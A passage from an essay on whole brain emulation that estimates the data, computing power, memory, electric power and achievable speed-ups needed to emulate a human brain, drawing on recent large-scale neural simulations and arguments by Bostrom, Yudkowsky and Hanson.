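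Other experiments could supply the missing "before" and "after". Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known patterns, and chemically fix a different batch at each of several times to measure its molecules. Each neuron would be measured only once, but comparing the batches would show how a typical neuron changes. The cost depends on how many combinations of cell type, state and activity need testing, and nobody knows that number. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Neurons in a dish lack the brain's normal activity, so researchers would need to check any rules they find in animals, for example by comparing trained and untrained animals at different times after training. Light microscopes can follow some synapses in a living animal for days, although they show little of the chemistry. Detailed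 simulations of the molecules in a single synapse might eventually replace some of this work.

Learning also depends on the state of the whole body. Stress, hormones and many drugs affect it, and even the worms in the 2023 experiment needed sleep to consolidate what they had learned. An emulation with good rules for each synapse but no realistic sleep might still fail to learn normally.

Much of this knowledge should not have to come from the person being emulated, because the basic rules are probably similar in everyone. Researchers could work them out once and reuse them, adjusting for genetic differences. The person's own brain would mainly have to supply what that person has learned over a lifetime.

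### Why the first emulations may be composites

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, partly because the data would come from many different sources. The wiring might come from one donor's brain and the protein maps from several others. Recordings of activity would come from living patients and animals, and the learning rules from cells in dishes. If part of the main donor's brain was badly preserved, the builders could fill the gap with typical wiring from someone else, but that would defeat the purpose if they were trying to copy a particular person.

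A generic emulation is also easier to test, because its builders could compare it with people in general. An emulation of a specific person has to remember things that only that person knew, and its builders could check this only if someone had recorded enough of those things beforehand.

However, human neurons do not correspond one to one from one brain to another, as a worm's do, so builders would have to combine brains by cell type, using average patterns of connection. If memories lie in particular synapses, averaging would remove them. A composite made entirely this way would have to learn almost everything, as a child does, so it would depend even more on the missing rules of plasticity than a copy of an adult would. Builders could avoid this by using one donor's wiring throughout and other brains only for the remaining settings, but the result might then hold fragments of that donor's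 memories, mixed with errors that nobody could recognise.

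## How much computing power would a human emulation need?

An emulation has to recalculate the state of every neuron and synapse many times for each second of brain time. Its computer must do the arithmetic quickly enough, hold all those states in memory and carry spikes between processors. Published estimates of how much arithmetic this takes differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, mainly because nobody knows how detailed the model has to be.

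### Building the estimate

The same two formulas apply to neurons and to synapses:

operations per second = number of parts × operations per update × updates per second

memory = number of parts × bytes per part

Modellers usually update the whole network every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second. The figures below assume 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the published range, most of the results should be about six times higher.

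Point neurons take the least computing power to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations (single additions or multiplications) per millisecond. If each synapse carries a signal that fades after a spike, each step takes two operations per synapse, one to make the signal fade and one to add it to the receiving neuron's total. The synapses then need about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the neurons because there are so many of them.

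The more detailed scenario in the 2025 report gives each neuron five compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. The synapses have short-term plasticity, modeled as a stock of neurotransmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates the computing power needed in an appendix that the AI model Claude drafted at the author's request, using the report's data files.

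| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, one neuron | 40,000 | 3.45 million |
| Operations per second, all neurons | 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Operations per second, one synapse | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Operations per second, all synapses | 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| H100 processors needed for the arithmetic | 51,000 | 209,000 |
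| Bytes per synapse | 12 | 16 |
| Memory for all synapses | 2.0 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| H100 processors needed for the memory | 26,000 | 34,000 |

The H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI data centres. It is no longer the newest, but people still use it as a unit for counting AI hardware. It performs 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100s, could emulate a human brain. According to the memo, their comparison uses the speed an H100 reaches when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, as AI programs do. That speed is much higher than the chip's speed on general-purpose arithmetic, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for the circuits that achieve it. On general-purpose arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would provide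 about half the computing power that the detailed scenario needs.

Neither column includes long-term plasticity. The memo estimates that adding it would roughly double both requirements, to about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and 5 petabytes. The estimates also exclude the computation needed to fit the model to data before it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate that, because it depends heavily on the model, the data and the fitting method.

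### The range from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ran from 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the coarse end of their scale to 10<sup>30</sup> towards the molecular end. Their memory estimates ran from 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits (about 0.6 petabytes), not far below the figures in the table, to 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits, nearly 90,000 times the world's digital storage in 2025.

Both scenarios in the table fall in the lower part of this range. The detailed one includes ion channels but not the chemistry inside the cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. Wang and Aimone (2024), two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, speculate in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons need more computing power than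 synapses.

Computers have improved a great deal since 2008, but the choice of level still matters. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Eight such machines would reach the detailed scenario's total, but reaching 10<sup>30</sup> would take nearly 600 billion. If an emulation needs that much molecular detail, no foreseeable computer will run it.

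People discussing AI often cite a much lower figure. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. That estimate is for a program that can use any method, so it is of little use for estimating the computing power needed to reproduce a brain's internal workings.

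### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

The computer also has to read data from memory fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic. In the detailed scenario, a computer that updates every synapse at every step has to read 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, or 27 exabytes a second in total. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the reading would take nine million H100s, more than forty times as many as the arithmetic. Even if clever reuse of data cut the traffic tenfold, the reading would still take 900,000 H100s.

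This gap has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has risen about threefold every two years, the speed of memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to roughly 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

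Spikes are also hard to send efficiently between chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each process (a separately running part of the program) exchanged spikes with an average of about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending these messages one at a time would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

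A spike takes time to travel down an axon, so the program often has dozens of steps in which to deliver it. Feng and colleagues used that time to bundle spikes heading the same way and to send them while other calculations continued. The whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

Even so, the simulation sustained 24 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used. More detailed neurons should use the hardware more efficiently, because they involve more arithmetic per byte of data. But the result is a good reason to distrust any estimate made by dividing the number of operations by a machine's advertised speed.

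### Computing only when a neuron fires

Most of the computation counted in these estimates is unnecessary. A neuron that fires once a second sends its synapses a new signal in only one of that second's 10,000 time steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

Point neurons need much less arithmetic if the signals from all of a neuron's synapses fade at the same rate, as in Shiu's fly model, because the program can then keep one running total for each neuron. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes two operations, all the synapses together need 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The whole brain then needs about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which fewer than 60 H100s could perform. But the computer still has to store the strength and target of every synapse, which at 8 bytes each takes 1.4 petabytes, or the memory of 17,000 H100s.

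The detailed synapses can work in a similar way. Between spikes, their stock of neurotransmitter recovers along a known curve, so the program can calculate the current value when the next spike arrives. By the memo's count, this takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating. The five-compartment neurons still need updating at every step, because their voltages change continuously. This limits the overall saving to about 44-fold in theory, and the memo's estimate for practice is between 10-fold and 50-fold. The main unknown is the overhead of delivering spikes between chips, since the published tests behind the estimate used a single processor. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in large, densely connected networks with a lot of firing, keeping track of the events can cancel much of the saving.

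The memo's estimate is about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for an emulation with event-driven synapses, long-term plasticity and, where possible, less precise numbers. Roughly 5,000 H100s could do that arithmetic, but holding the synapses in memory would take about 40,000.

The memo's preferred figure of 20,000 H100s is lower because it assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses. The figure of 40,000 is safer, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. In an emulation of a particular person, deleting synapses would also mean discarding part of an expensive scan without knowing what those synapses did.

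Even 40,000 H100s may be too few if neurons fire more than once a second on average. At one spike a second, simulating the synapses would require moving about 11 petabytes of data a second, and processors reach only 10 to 30 per cent of their normal memory speed when the data are scattered. Moving the data would therefore take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. At three spikes a second it would take three times as many, and memory speed could again matter more than memory size.

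### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, or with far fewer neurons in much more detail.

| Model | Year | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University | 2024 | 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion |
| Mouse cortex, on Fugaku | 2025 | 145,728 computers ("nodes") | 9 million | 26 billion |
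| Random network, on Leonardo | 2025 | 1,024 graphics processors | 230 million | 2.6 trillion |
| Human brain, on LineShine | 2026 | 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

#### Fudan University, 2024

Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai inferred their model's wiring from MRI scans. The model has about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas a real brain has around 2,000. Wang and Aimone say that it includes roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, but the true share could be from a twentieth to more than a quarter, depending on which estimate of the total is right. All the neurons follow the same simplified model. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of real time, according to the memo, so one second of brain activity took two minutes to simulate.

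Lu's team fitted the model to functional MRI recordings of people at rest and during a visual task. Wang and Aimone call it the first simulation of this size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but say such experiments can describe the brain only "in broad strokes".

#### Fugaku and JUPITER, 2025

The mouse-cortex model on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, took the opposite approach, simulating detailed neurons with about 2,900 synapses each across 86 connected regions. Researchers could use it to watch damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread through a network, according to Dueweke's article for the Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Each node of Fugaku handled about 60 neurons, while each node of LineShine handled nearly five million much simpler ones. The two machines are very different, but most of that gap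 comes from the extra detail in the mouse-cortex model.

A European team has prepared software for running a far larger model, with much simpler neurons, on JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) calculate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. This is a projection, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team had demonstrated it. The largest network they ran used 1,024 processors of Leonardo, an Italian machine. To estimate what bigger networks would need, they had four processors build their share of a large network without simulating any activity.

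Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model, of 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex involved in vision. It has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds on 32 processors. Markus Diesmann, a member of the team, told New Scientist that large networks can do things that small ones can't, which is a reason to build full-size models even if their wiring is only approximate.

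#### LineShine, 2026

Feng and colleagues' simulation has the most synapses of the four, about 1,200 per neuron. They divided the brain into roughly 20,000 blocks and gave each cortical block neurons in proportion to its grey matter on an MRI scan. They took the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another from a second kind of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. Each block contains a standard circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The program draws synaptic strengths and delays at random, and random background input keeps the neurons active. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. They give no speed relative to real time.

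The program can also avoid storing most of its synapses. It generates them at random from a fixed starting number, so it can generate the same ones again whenever a neuron fires. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of its previous level. An emulation could not regenerate its synapses this way, because they would come from a scan of a real brain and no short formula would reproduce them.

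#### Why these are not emulations

These runs are good evidence that present computers can simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, at least if the neurons are simple, but not that anyone can emulate a human brain. MRI is far too coarse to show which neurons connect, so both human models lack the synapse-level connectome that even a minimal emulation needs, and they could not contain anybody's memories. Shiu's fly model has about a millionth as many neurons, but it is much closer to an emulation because it uses a synapse-level connectome from a real fly.

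The tests are correspondingly weak. Each point in a functional MRI recording averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so very different networks could match the same recording well. Feng and colleagues compared the firing of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of their model, but acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match MRI signals well. More processors wouldn't supply the missing information, which has to come from scans and recordings.

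### Electric power

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 40,000 of them would need up to 28 megawatts, the power used by 1.4 million brains. The version that updates every synapse at every step would need about 146 megawatts for arithmetic alone, and far more with enough processors to move the data. Cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre would add to both figures.

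Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's design by computing mainly when spikes arrive, may narrow the gap. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these systems for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses. Hala Point's neurons are also simple, and the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations are hard to adapt to event-driven hardware.

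Electricity would still be a small part of the bill. At the memo's price of $2 an hour per processor, renting 40,000 H100s to run one emulation in real time would cost $80,000 an hour. Powering the processors would account for less than $3,000 of that at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

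## Would an emulation think faster than a brain?

Those costs are for an emulation running in real time. Many people who write about emulation expect it to run much faster, some of them a million times faster. The speed-up factor is the number of seconds of brain time that a computer simulates per second of clock time, so a factor of 1 is real time. The argument for a very large factor starts from the fact that nerve cells are slow compared with electronics.

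### The signal-speed argument

Bostrom makes the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Yudkowsky uses similar figures in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), as does Hanson in the *Scales* chapter of *The Age of Em*.

| Comparison | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
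| Operating rate (Bostrom) | 200 spikes a second at most | 2 billion cycles a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed (Bostrom) | 120 m/s at most | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million |
| Signal speed (Yudkowsky) | 1 to 100 m/s | Speed of light | More than a million |
| Signal speed (Hanson) | 0.5 to 120 m/s | About half the speed of light | 1 million to 300 million |
| Reaction time (Hanson) | At least 20 milliseconds | 1.5 trillionths of a second | 10 billion |

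Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concludes that it should be physically possible to speed up thinking at least a millionfold without smaller, colder or more exotic computers. A year of thought would then take 31 seconds. Hanson also considers a millionfold speedup feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

Bostrom gives examples of what such speeds would mean. In a passage quoted by *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the 10,000-fold emulation could watch it fall for several hours, according to Bostrom. (A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

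These ratios set a rough physical limit on an emulation's speed, but they don't predict how fast a real machine would run. The brain can work with slow neurons because billions of them operate at once. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience, which holds that anything a person does in a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, because a neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second. A computer has to finish the work of all the neurons involved in one step before it starts the next. An emulation's speed therefore depends on how much work each step takes, how quickly the processors can fetch data, and how long they need to exchange results.

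### How much work is one step?

Hanson allows for some of this work in his estimate. He reasons that if a parallel program took 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits to calculate whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

The million-fold estimate is weak because it assumes a switching time of 1.5 trillionths of a second, which is a record for a single circuit. Whole processors run at a few billion cycles a second. At Bostrom's figure of 2 billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the speed-up over a 20-millisecond reaction falls to 4,000-fold.

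Ten thousand cycles is also too few for a detailed model. The five-compartment neuron described earlier needs about 345 operations for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 69,000 for 20 milliseconds. A processor that did one operation per cycle would simulate that neuron about 580 times faster than real time. At that speed it could simulate only one neuron, so the emulation would need 86 billion such processors, before counting any synapses. Some of the operations could run in parallel, which would raise the speed limit, but not by a factor of a thousand.

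Higher clock speeds are unlikely to close the gap. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the speed at which chips carry out steps in sequence had barely risen since 2004. Chips have improved since then mostly by carrying out more steps in parallel.

Yudkowsky makes a separate argument based on heat. At room temperature, each irreversible one-bit operation must release a minimum amount of heat. A computer at that limit could do about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> of these operations a second on the brain's 20 watts. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each activated once a second, an emulation running a million times faster could use about 70 one-bit operations for each activation.

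That is too few for the detailed synapse model, which needs about 100 arithmetic operations per spike, each taking an ordinary chip a thousand or more one-bit steps. A millionfold emulation using this model would need tens of kilowatts even if its hardware were as efficient as physics allows, and no existing chip comes close to that limit. The heat argument doesn't rule out a millionfold speed-up, but it supports one only for much simpler models or for machines that use far more power than a brain.

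### How far can a signal travel in time?

Suppose, as an illustration, that the processors have to exchange spikes once per millisecond of brain time. This is about how long the fastest axons take to carry a signal across the brain. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, so the speed-up sets a limit on the size of the machine:

| Speed-up | Clock time between exchanges | Distance light covers in fibre |
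|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 millisecond | 200 km |
| 10 | 100 microseconds | 20 km |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 2 km |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 200 m |
| 10,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 20 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 20 cm |

Light in fibre travels only about 1.7 million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons, which limits how large the machine can be at a given speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, it has to fit into a large building, and at a million, it has to be about the size of a brain. Hanson states that this speed ratio is the maximum speed-up for hardware as large as a brain, and that smaller hardware could run proportionally faster.

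Bostrom uses the same ratio to argue that electronic minds could be enormous. If a signal has to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most a sphere about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. But a designer would have to trade size against speed, because a machine that large would think at about the speed of a brain, and one a million times faster would have to be about the size of a brain.

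Distance causes only part of the delay. A message takes about a microsecond even between neighbouring computers in a good cluster, which is all the time available at a speed-up of 1,000. Each process in the LineShine simulation exchanged spikes with about 19,000 others, and no present network could complete that many exchanges in a microsecond.

On the other hand, distant parts of the brain could usually exchange signals less often than once per millisecond, because most axons are much slower than 120 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, a spike takes about 15 milliseconds to cross the brain, and a program could use that time to deliver it. Neurons with shorter delays between them tend to be close together, so a program could put many of them on the same chip. Gap junctions are harder to simulate because they connect neighbouring cells with almost no delay. Sandberg and Bostrom note that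 they greatly increase the computation a simulation needs.

### How fast can a chip read its memory?

An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds. A program that read the whole memory once per simulated millisecond would run about 24 times slower than a brain, or about 240 times slower with the usual steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

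The event-driven programs described earlier avoid most of this reading, but moving data still limits their speed. At one spike a second per neuron, a real-time human emulation needs 40,000 H100s to hold its synapses but only 12,000 to 36,000 to move its data. The 40,000 processors could therefore run it at about 1.1 to 3.3 times real time, or 0.4 to 1.1 times at three spikes a second.

To go faster, the operators would have to spread the synapses over more processors, so that each has less to read. By this measure, a 1,000-fold speed-up would take 12 million to 36 million H100s, and a machine that large would run into the limit on distance.

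As a rough illustration, suppose that a single-storey data centre fits 32 processors into a rack and needs 2.5 square metres per rack, including the aisles. To run at 300 times real time, the hall would have to be between 530 and 920 metres wide. Light in fibre covers about 670 metres in the time between exchanges at that speed, so its travel time would limit present hardware to a few hundred times real time. Denser racks, several floors or a layout that used the brain's own delays would raise this limit, and ordinary network delays would lower it.

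Small brains largely avoid the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a single processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. A fly's 50 million synapses take up 0.4 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, which an H100 can read in about 0.12 milliseconds, and no data has to cross a network. The first models to run many times faster than the animal will therefore probably be of flies, but their speed will be weak evidence of how fast a human emulation could run.

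### Speeds that machines have reached

When Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed brain simulations in 2008, most ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology. They included these:

- A network of 22 million six-compartment neurons took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second.
- A network of 8 million much simpler neurons, on half as many processors, ran only ten times slower than real time.
- A network of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons on just 27 processors took 50 days per second, a slowdown of 4.2 million.

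Sandberg and Bostrom attributed this pattern more to research habits than to any limit on speed. Researchers choose the largest model their computer can handle, and simulate only the few seconds they need to compare with an experiment. This seems right, and it explains why faster computers have not made large simulations faster. The 2024 Fudan model still ran at about 1/120 of real time. A team could gain speed by simulating a smaller network, but not if it wants to emulate a human brain.

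Simulations of small networks already run faster than real time. *FPGAFly* (2026) cites a system called neuroAIx that runs a standard model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. That model has roughly 80,000 neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain. An earlier system, SpiNNaker, ran a cortical model in real time and used less energy than conventional supercomputers, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026).

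#### Circuits that behave like neurons

The largest measured speed-ups come from BrainScaleS, a family of neuromorphic systems that replaces most of the arithmetic with physical circuits. In an ordinary simulation, a processor calculates each neuron's next voltage from an equation. In BrainScaleS, an analogue circuit follows a similar equation, so its voltage rises and falls as the neuron's would, and digital links carry the spikes. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the transistors and capacitors determine the circuits' speed, and that the designers chose values that make the circuits 10,000 times faster than neurons.

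A BrainScaleS wafer, a disc of silicon covered with connected chips, holds up to 180,000 neurons and 40 million synapses and runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, and *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives its speed-up as 1,000. At that speed, a day of learning takes less than a minute and a half, and *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) describes the main use as running long experiments or many repeated trials quickly.

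This is strong evidence that networks of spiking neurons can run a thousand times faster than biological ones. Each circuit has its own place on the chip, as each neuron has in a brain, so adding neurons does not slow down the ones already there. But the circuits implement one fairly simple neuron model, and 512 neurons can communicate far more easily than 86 billion.

The speed is also hard to reduce. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the original circuits use large currents and small capacitors, so they cannot produce the slow changes needed to interact with the world in real time. A person could not hold an ordinary conversation with an emulation whose speed was fixed at 10,000 times a human's. The paper also says that the system is neither compact nor low-power, and a very fast human emulation would have to be both.

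#### The fly on Loihi 2

The FlyWire map is the largest connectome so far to be simulated on neuromorphic hardware with a reported speed advantage. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted the whole map onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Their model ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and its advantage grew when fewer neurons were active.

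That comparison is between two kinds of computer, so it does not show a speed-up over biology. A simulation can run a hundred times faster than another and still be slower than a fly's brain. The result does show that this hardware can speed up the simulation of a real connectome, with its irregular connections. Fitting the connectome onto the chips was difficult because each chip has limited memory for a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections. This would be harder for a human brain, whose neurons have many more connections than a fly's.

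### What does extra speed cost?

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from perhaps a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. The brain is so parallel that its work is easy to divide among processors. Doubling the number of processors halves the work each must do, so the emulation runs twice as fast for twice the money. An hour of thought therefore costs about the same at any speed in this range. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost remains proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed.

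A simple model shows where that limit comes from. Let *d* be the brain time between exchanges, *W* the total processor time needed for the calculations in that period, *n* the number of processors, and *L* the delay for each exchange, which extra processors cannot shorten. Then

speed-up = *d* / (*W*/*n* + *L*)

processor time used per exchange = *W* + *nL*

While *L* is small compared with *W*/*n*, doubling *n* almost doubles the speed. As *n* grows, the speed-up approaches a maximum of *d*/*L*. If exchanges happen every millisecond of brain time and each takes 10 microseconds, that maximum is 100. Running at 50 times brain speed would cost twice as much per hour of thought as running slowly, because the processors would spend half their time waiting. Running at 90 times brain speed would cost ten times as much as running slowly.

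By this model, cost can be proportional to speed, as Hanson says, but only up to a limit that depends on the network. Reaching a million times brain speed would require network exchanges that take less than a nanosecond. In *Scales*, Hanson also allows that the top cheap speed will be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

By the memory estimate above, a speed-up of 1,000 would take 12 million to 36 million H100s, which at $2 an hour each would cost $24 million to $72 million per hour of clock time. That is $24,000 to $72,000 per hour of thought, no more than at real time. But the processors would draw up to 8 to 25 gigawatts, as much as a medium-sized country. At a million times real time they would draw up to 25 terawatts, several times the world's electricity supply. Future hardware will use less energy per operation, but a machine the size of a brain running at a million times real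 time would melt unless that energy fell by an enormous factor.

Storage costs limit how slowly an emulation can run economically. Slowing it down saves money only while processing is the main cost, because even a paused emulation has to store its memories. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports that Hanson puts the slowest economical speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. On H100s the saving would end at a much higher speed, because memory already determines how many processors a real-time emulation needs. Running it at a tenth of the speed on the same machine would make each hour of thought ten times as expensive. Hanson's slow emulations would need to keep their brain states on much cheaper storage than a processor's fast memory.

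#### Faster minds or more of them?

If the hardware an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, enough hardware for a thousand emulations at normal speed could instead run one at 1,000 times real time. Yudkowsky argues that speed is usually worth more than extra copies. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the slow ones cannot always match its speed on a single task, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

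Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on their moves. About 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. The example is weakened by the fact that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions. Most of the team were also much worse at chess than Kasparov, a problem that copies of one excellent emulation would not have.

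In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. He expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one mind that does two related jobs doesn't have to explain anything to a colleague. But he does not think speed would contribute much to economic growth, which he expects to accelerate mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

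A faster emulation is not necessarily more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so speeding up a mind does not by itself count as making it smarter. A person who cannot follow a proof may still fail to follow it after a thousand years of trying.

### Waiting for the physical world

Fast thinking saves little time when most of a project consists of waiting. If a fraction *p* of a project is thought and the rest is physical work that nobody can speed up, then an emulation with speed-up *S* finishes it faster by a factor of

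1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*S*)

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project's time, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project 9.9 times faster, and thinking a million times faster makes it only 10 times faster.

Fields differ in how much of their research is thinking. Yudkowsky contrasts theoretical mathematics, which needs little besides thought, with particle physics and astronomy, where researchers wait for expensive instruments. If every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that researchers' thinking rather than equipment limits most fields. That inference is too strong. Laboratories also close because the people who go home at night do the physical work, and faster thinking would not speed up their hands or their cell cultures.

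As Yudkowsky points out, people would respond to the delay by building faster instruments and robots, which would become much more valuable once thinking was fast. People have had little reason to do so while they could think only at the speed of a human brain. Building them would take time, however, and they would not speed up some processes, such as the growth of an animal.

Hanson works out what surroundings an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need. It would suit a body about a millimetre tall, because small bodies move faster than large ones and a body is easiest to control when its natural movements match the speed of its brain. It would more often work in virtual reality, which would have to run at the same speed. Two such emulations could talk without a noticeable delay only if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. A human reaction takes about a tenth of a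 second, which at this speed becomes a tenth of a millisecond, and light travels 30 kilometres in that time, or 15 kilometres each way. If a human colleague took two seconds to answer, the emulation would experience a wait of 33 minutes.

A fast emulation would also age quickly in calendar time. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience three centuries in less than four months. Errors in the model would also show up sooner. If slightly wrong learning rules made the emulation noticeably unlike the original person after a year of experience, the change would take under nine hours at that speed.

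### First and later emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time, with the available computing power limiting how long they could run. The memory figures support this estimate, since a machine just large enough to hold a detailed human emulation would run it between a few times slower and a few times faster than a brain. If the model needed much more chemistry than the five-compartment version, it would run slower.

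The first emulation could be faster if scanning or neuroscience, rather than computing, held the project up for decades. This possibility matters in Sandberg's forecasting model. Hardware might then be plentiful, and the emulation's owners could buy many times the minimum number of processors. Tens of times real time seems achievable on large general-purpose clusters, and a few hundred might be possible with a network built for the purpose.

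A speed-up of about 1,000 is plausible for later emulations on specialised hardware. BrainScaleS shows that the circuits can be fast enough, so the difficulty is size. At 40 million synapses per wafer, a human brain would need more than 4 million wafers. If each took up 10 litres with its power supply and cooling, they would fill a 35-metre cube. Light could cross it easily in the microsecond available at 1,000 times real time, but not in the 100 nanoseconds available at 10,000. Denser hardware might allow a speed-up of 10,000. A speed-up of a million would require fitting the whole emulation into roughly the volume of a brain and removing the heat, and nobody has a design for such a machine.

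Chalmers describes an older argument for a "speed explosion", in which emulated engineers speed themselves up by designing faster computers. If human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, engineers who run on those computers will need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, until they reach whatever limit physics sets. Yudkowsky, who once made this argument, had largely given it up by 2013, partly because new chip factories no longer made individual operations much faster. Emulations face a further problem, because more transistors would let each machine hold more minds, or more detailed ones, but would not make a signal cross the machine any sooner. To run faster, the engineers would have to shrink the whole computer each time, then wait for someone to build it.

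## When do experts expect a human emulation?

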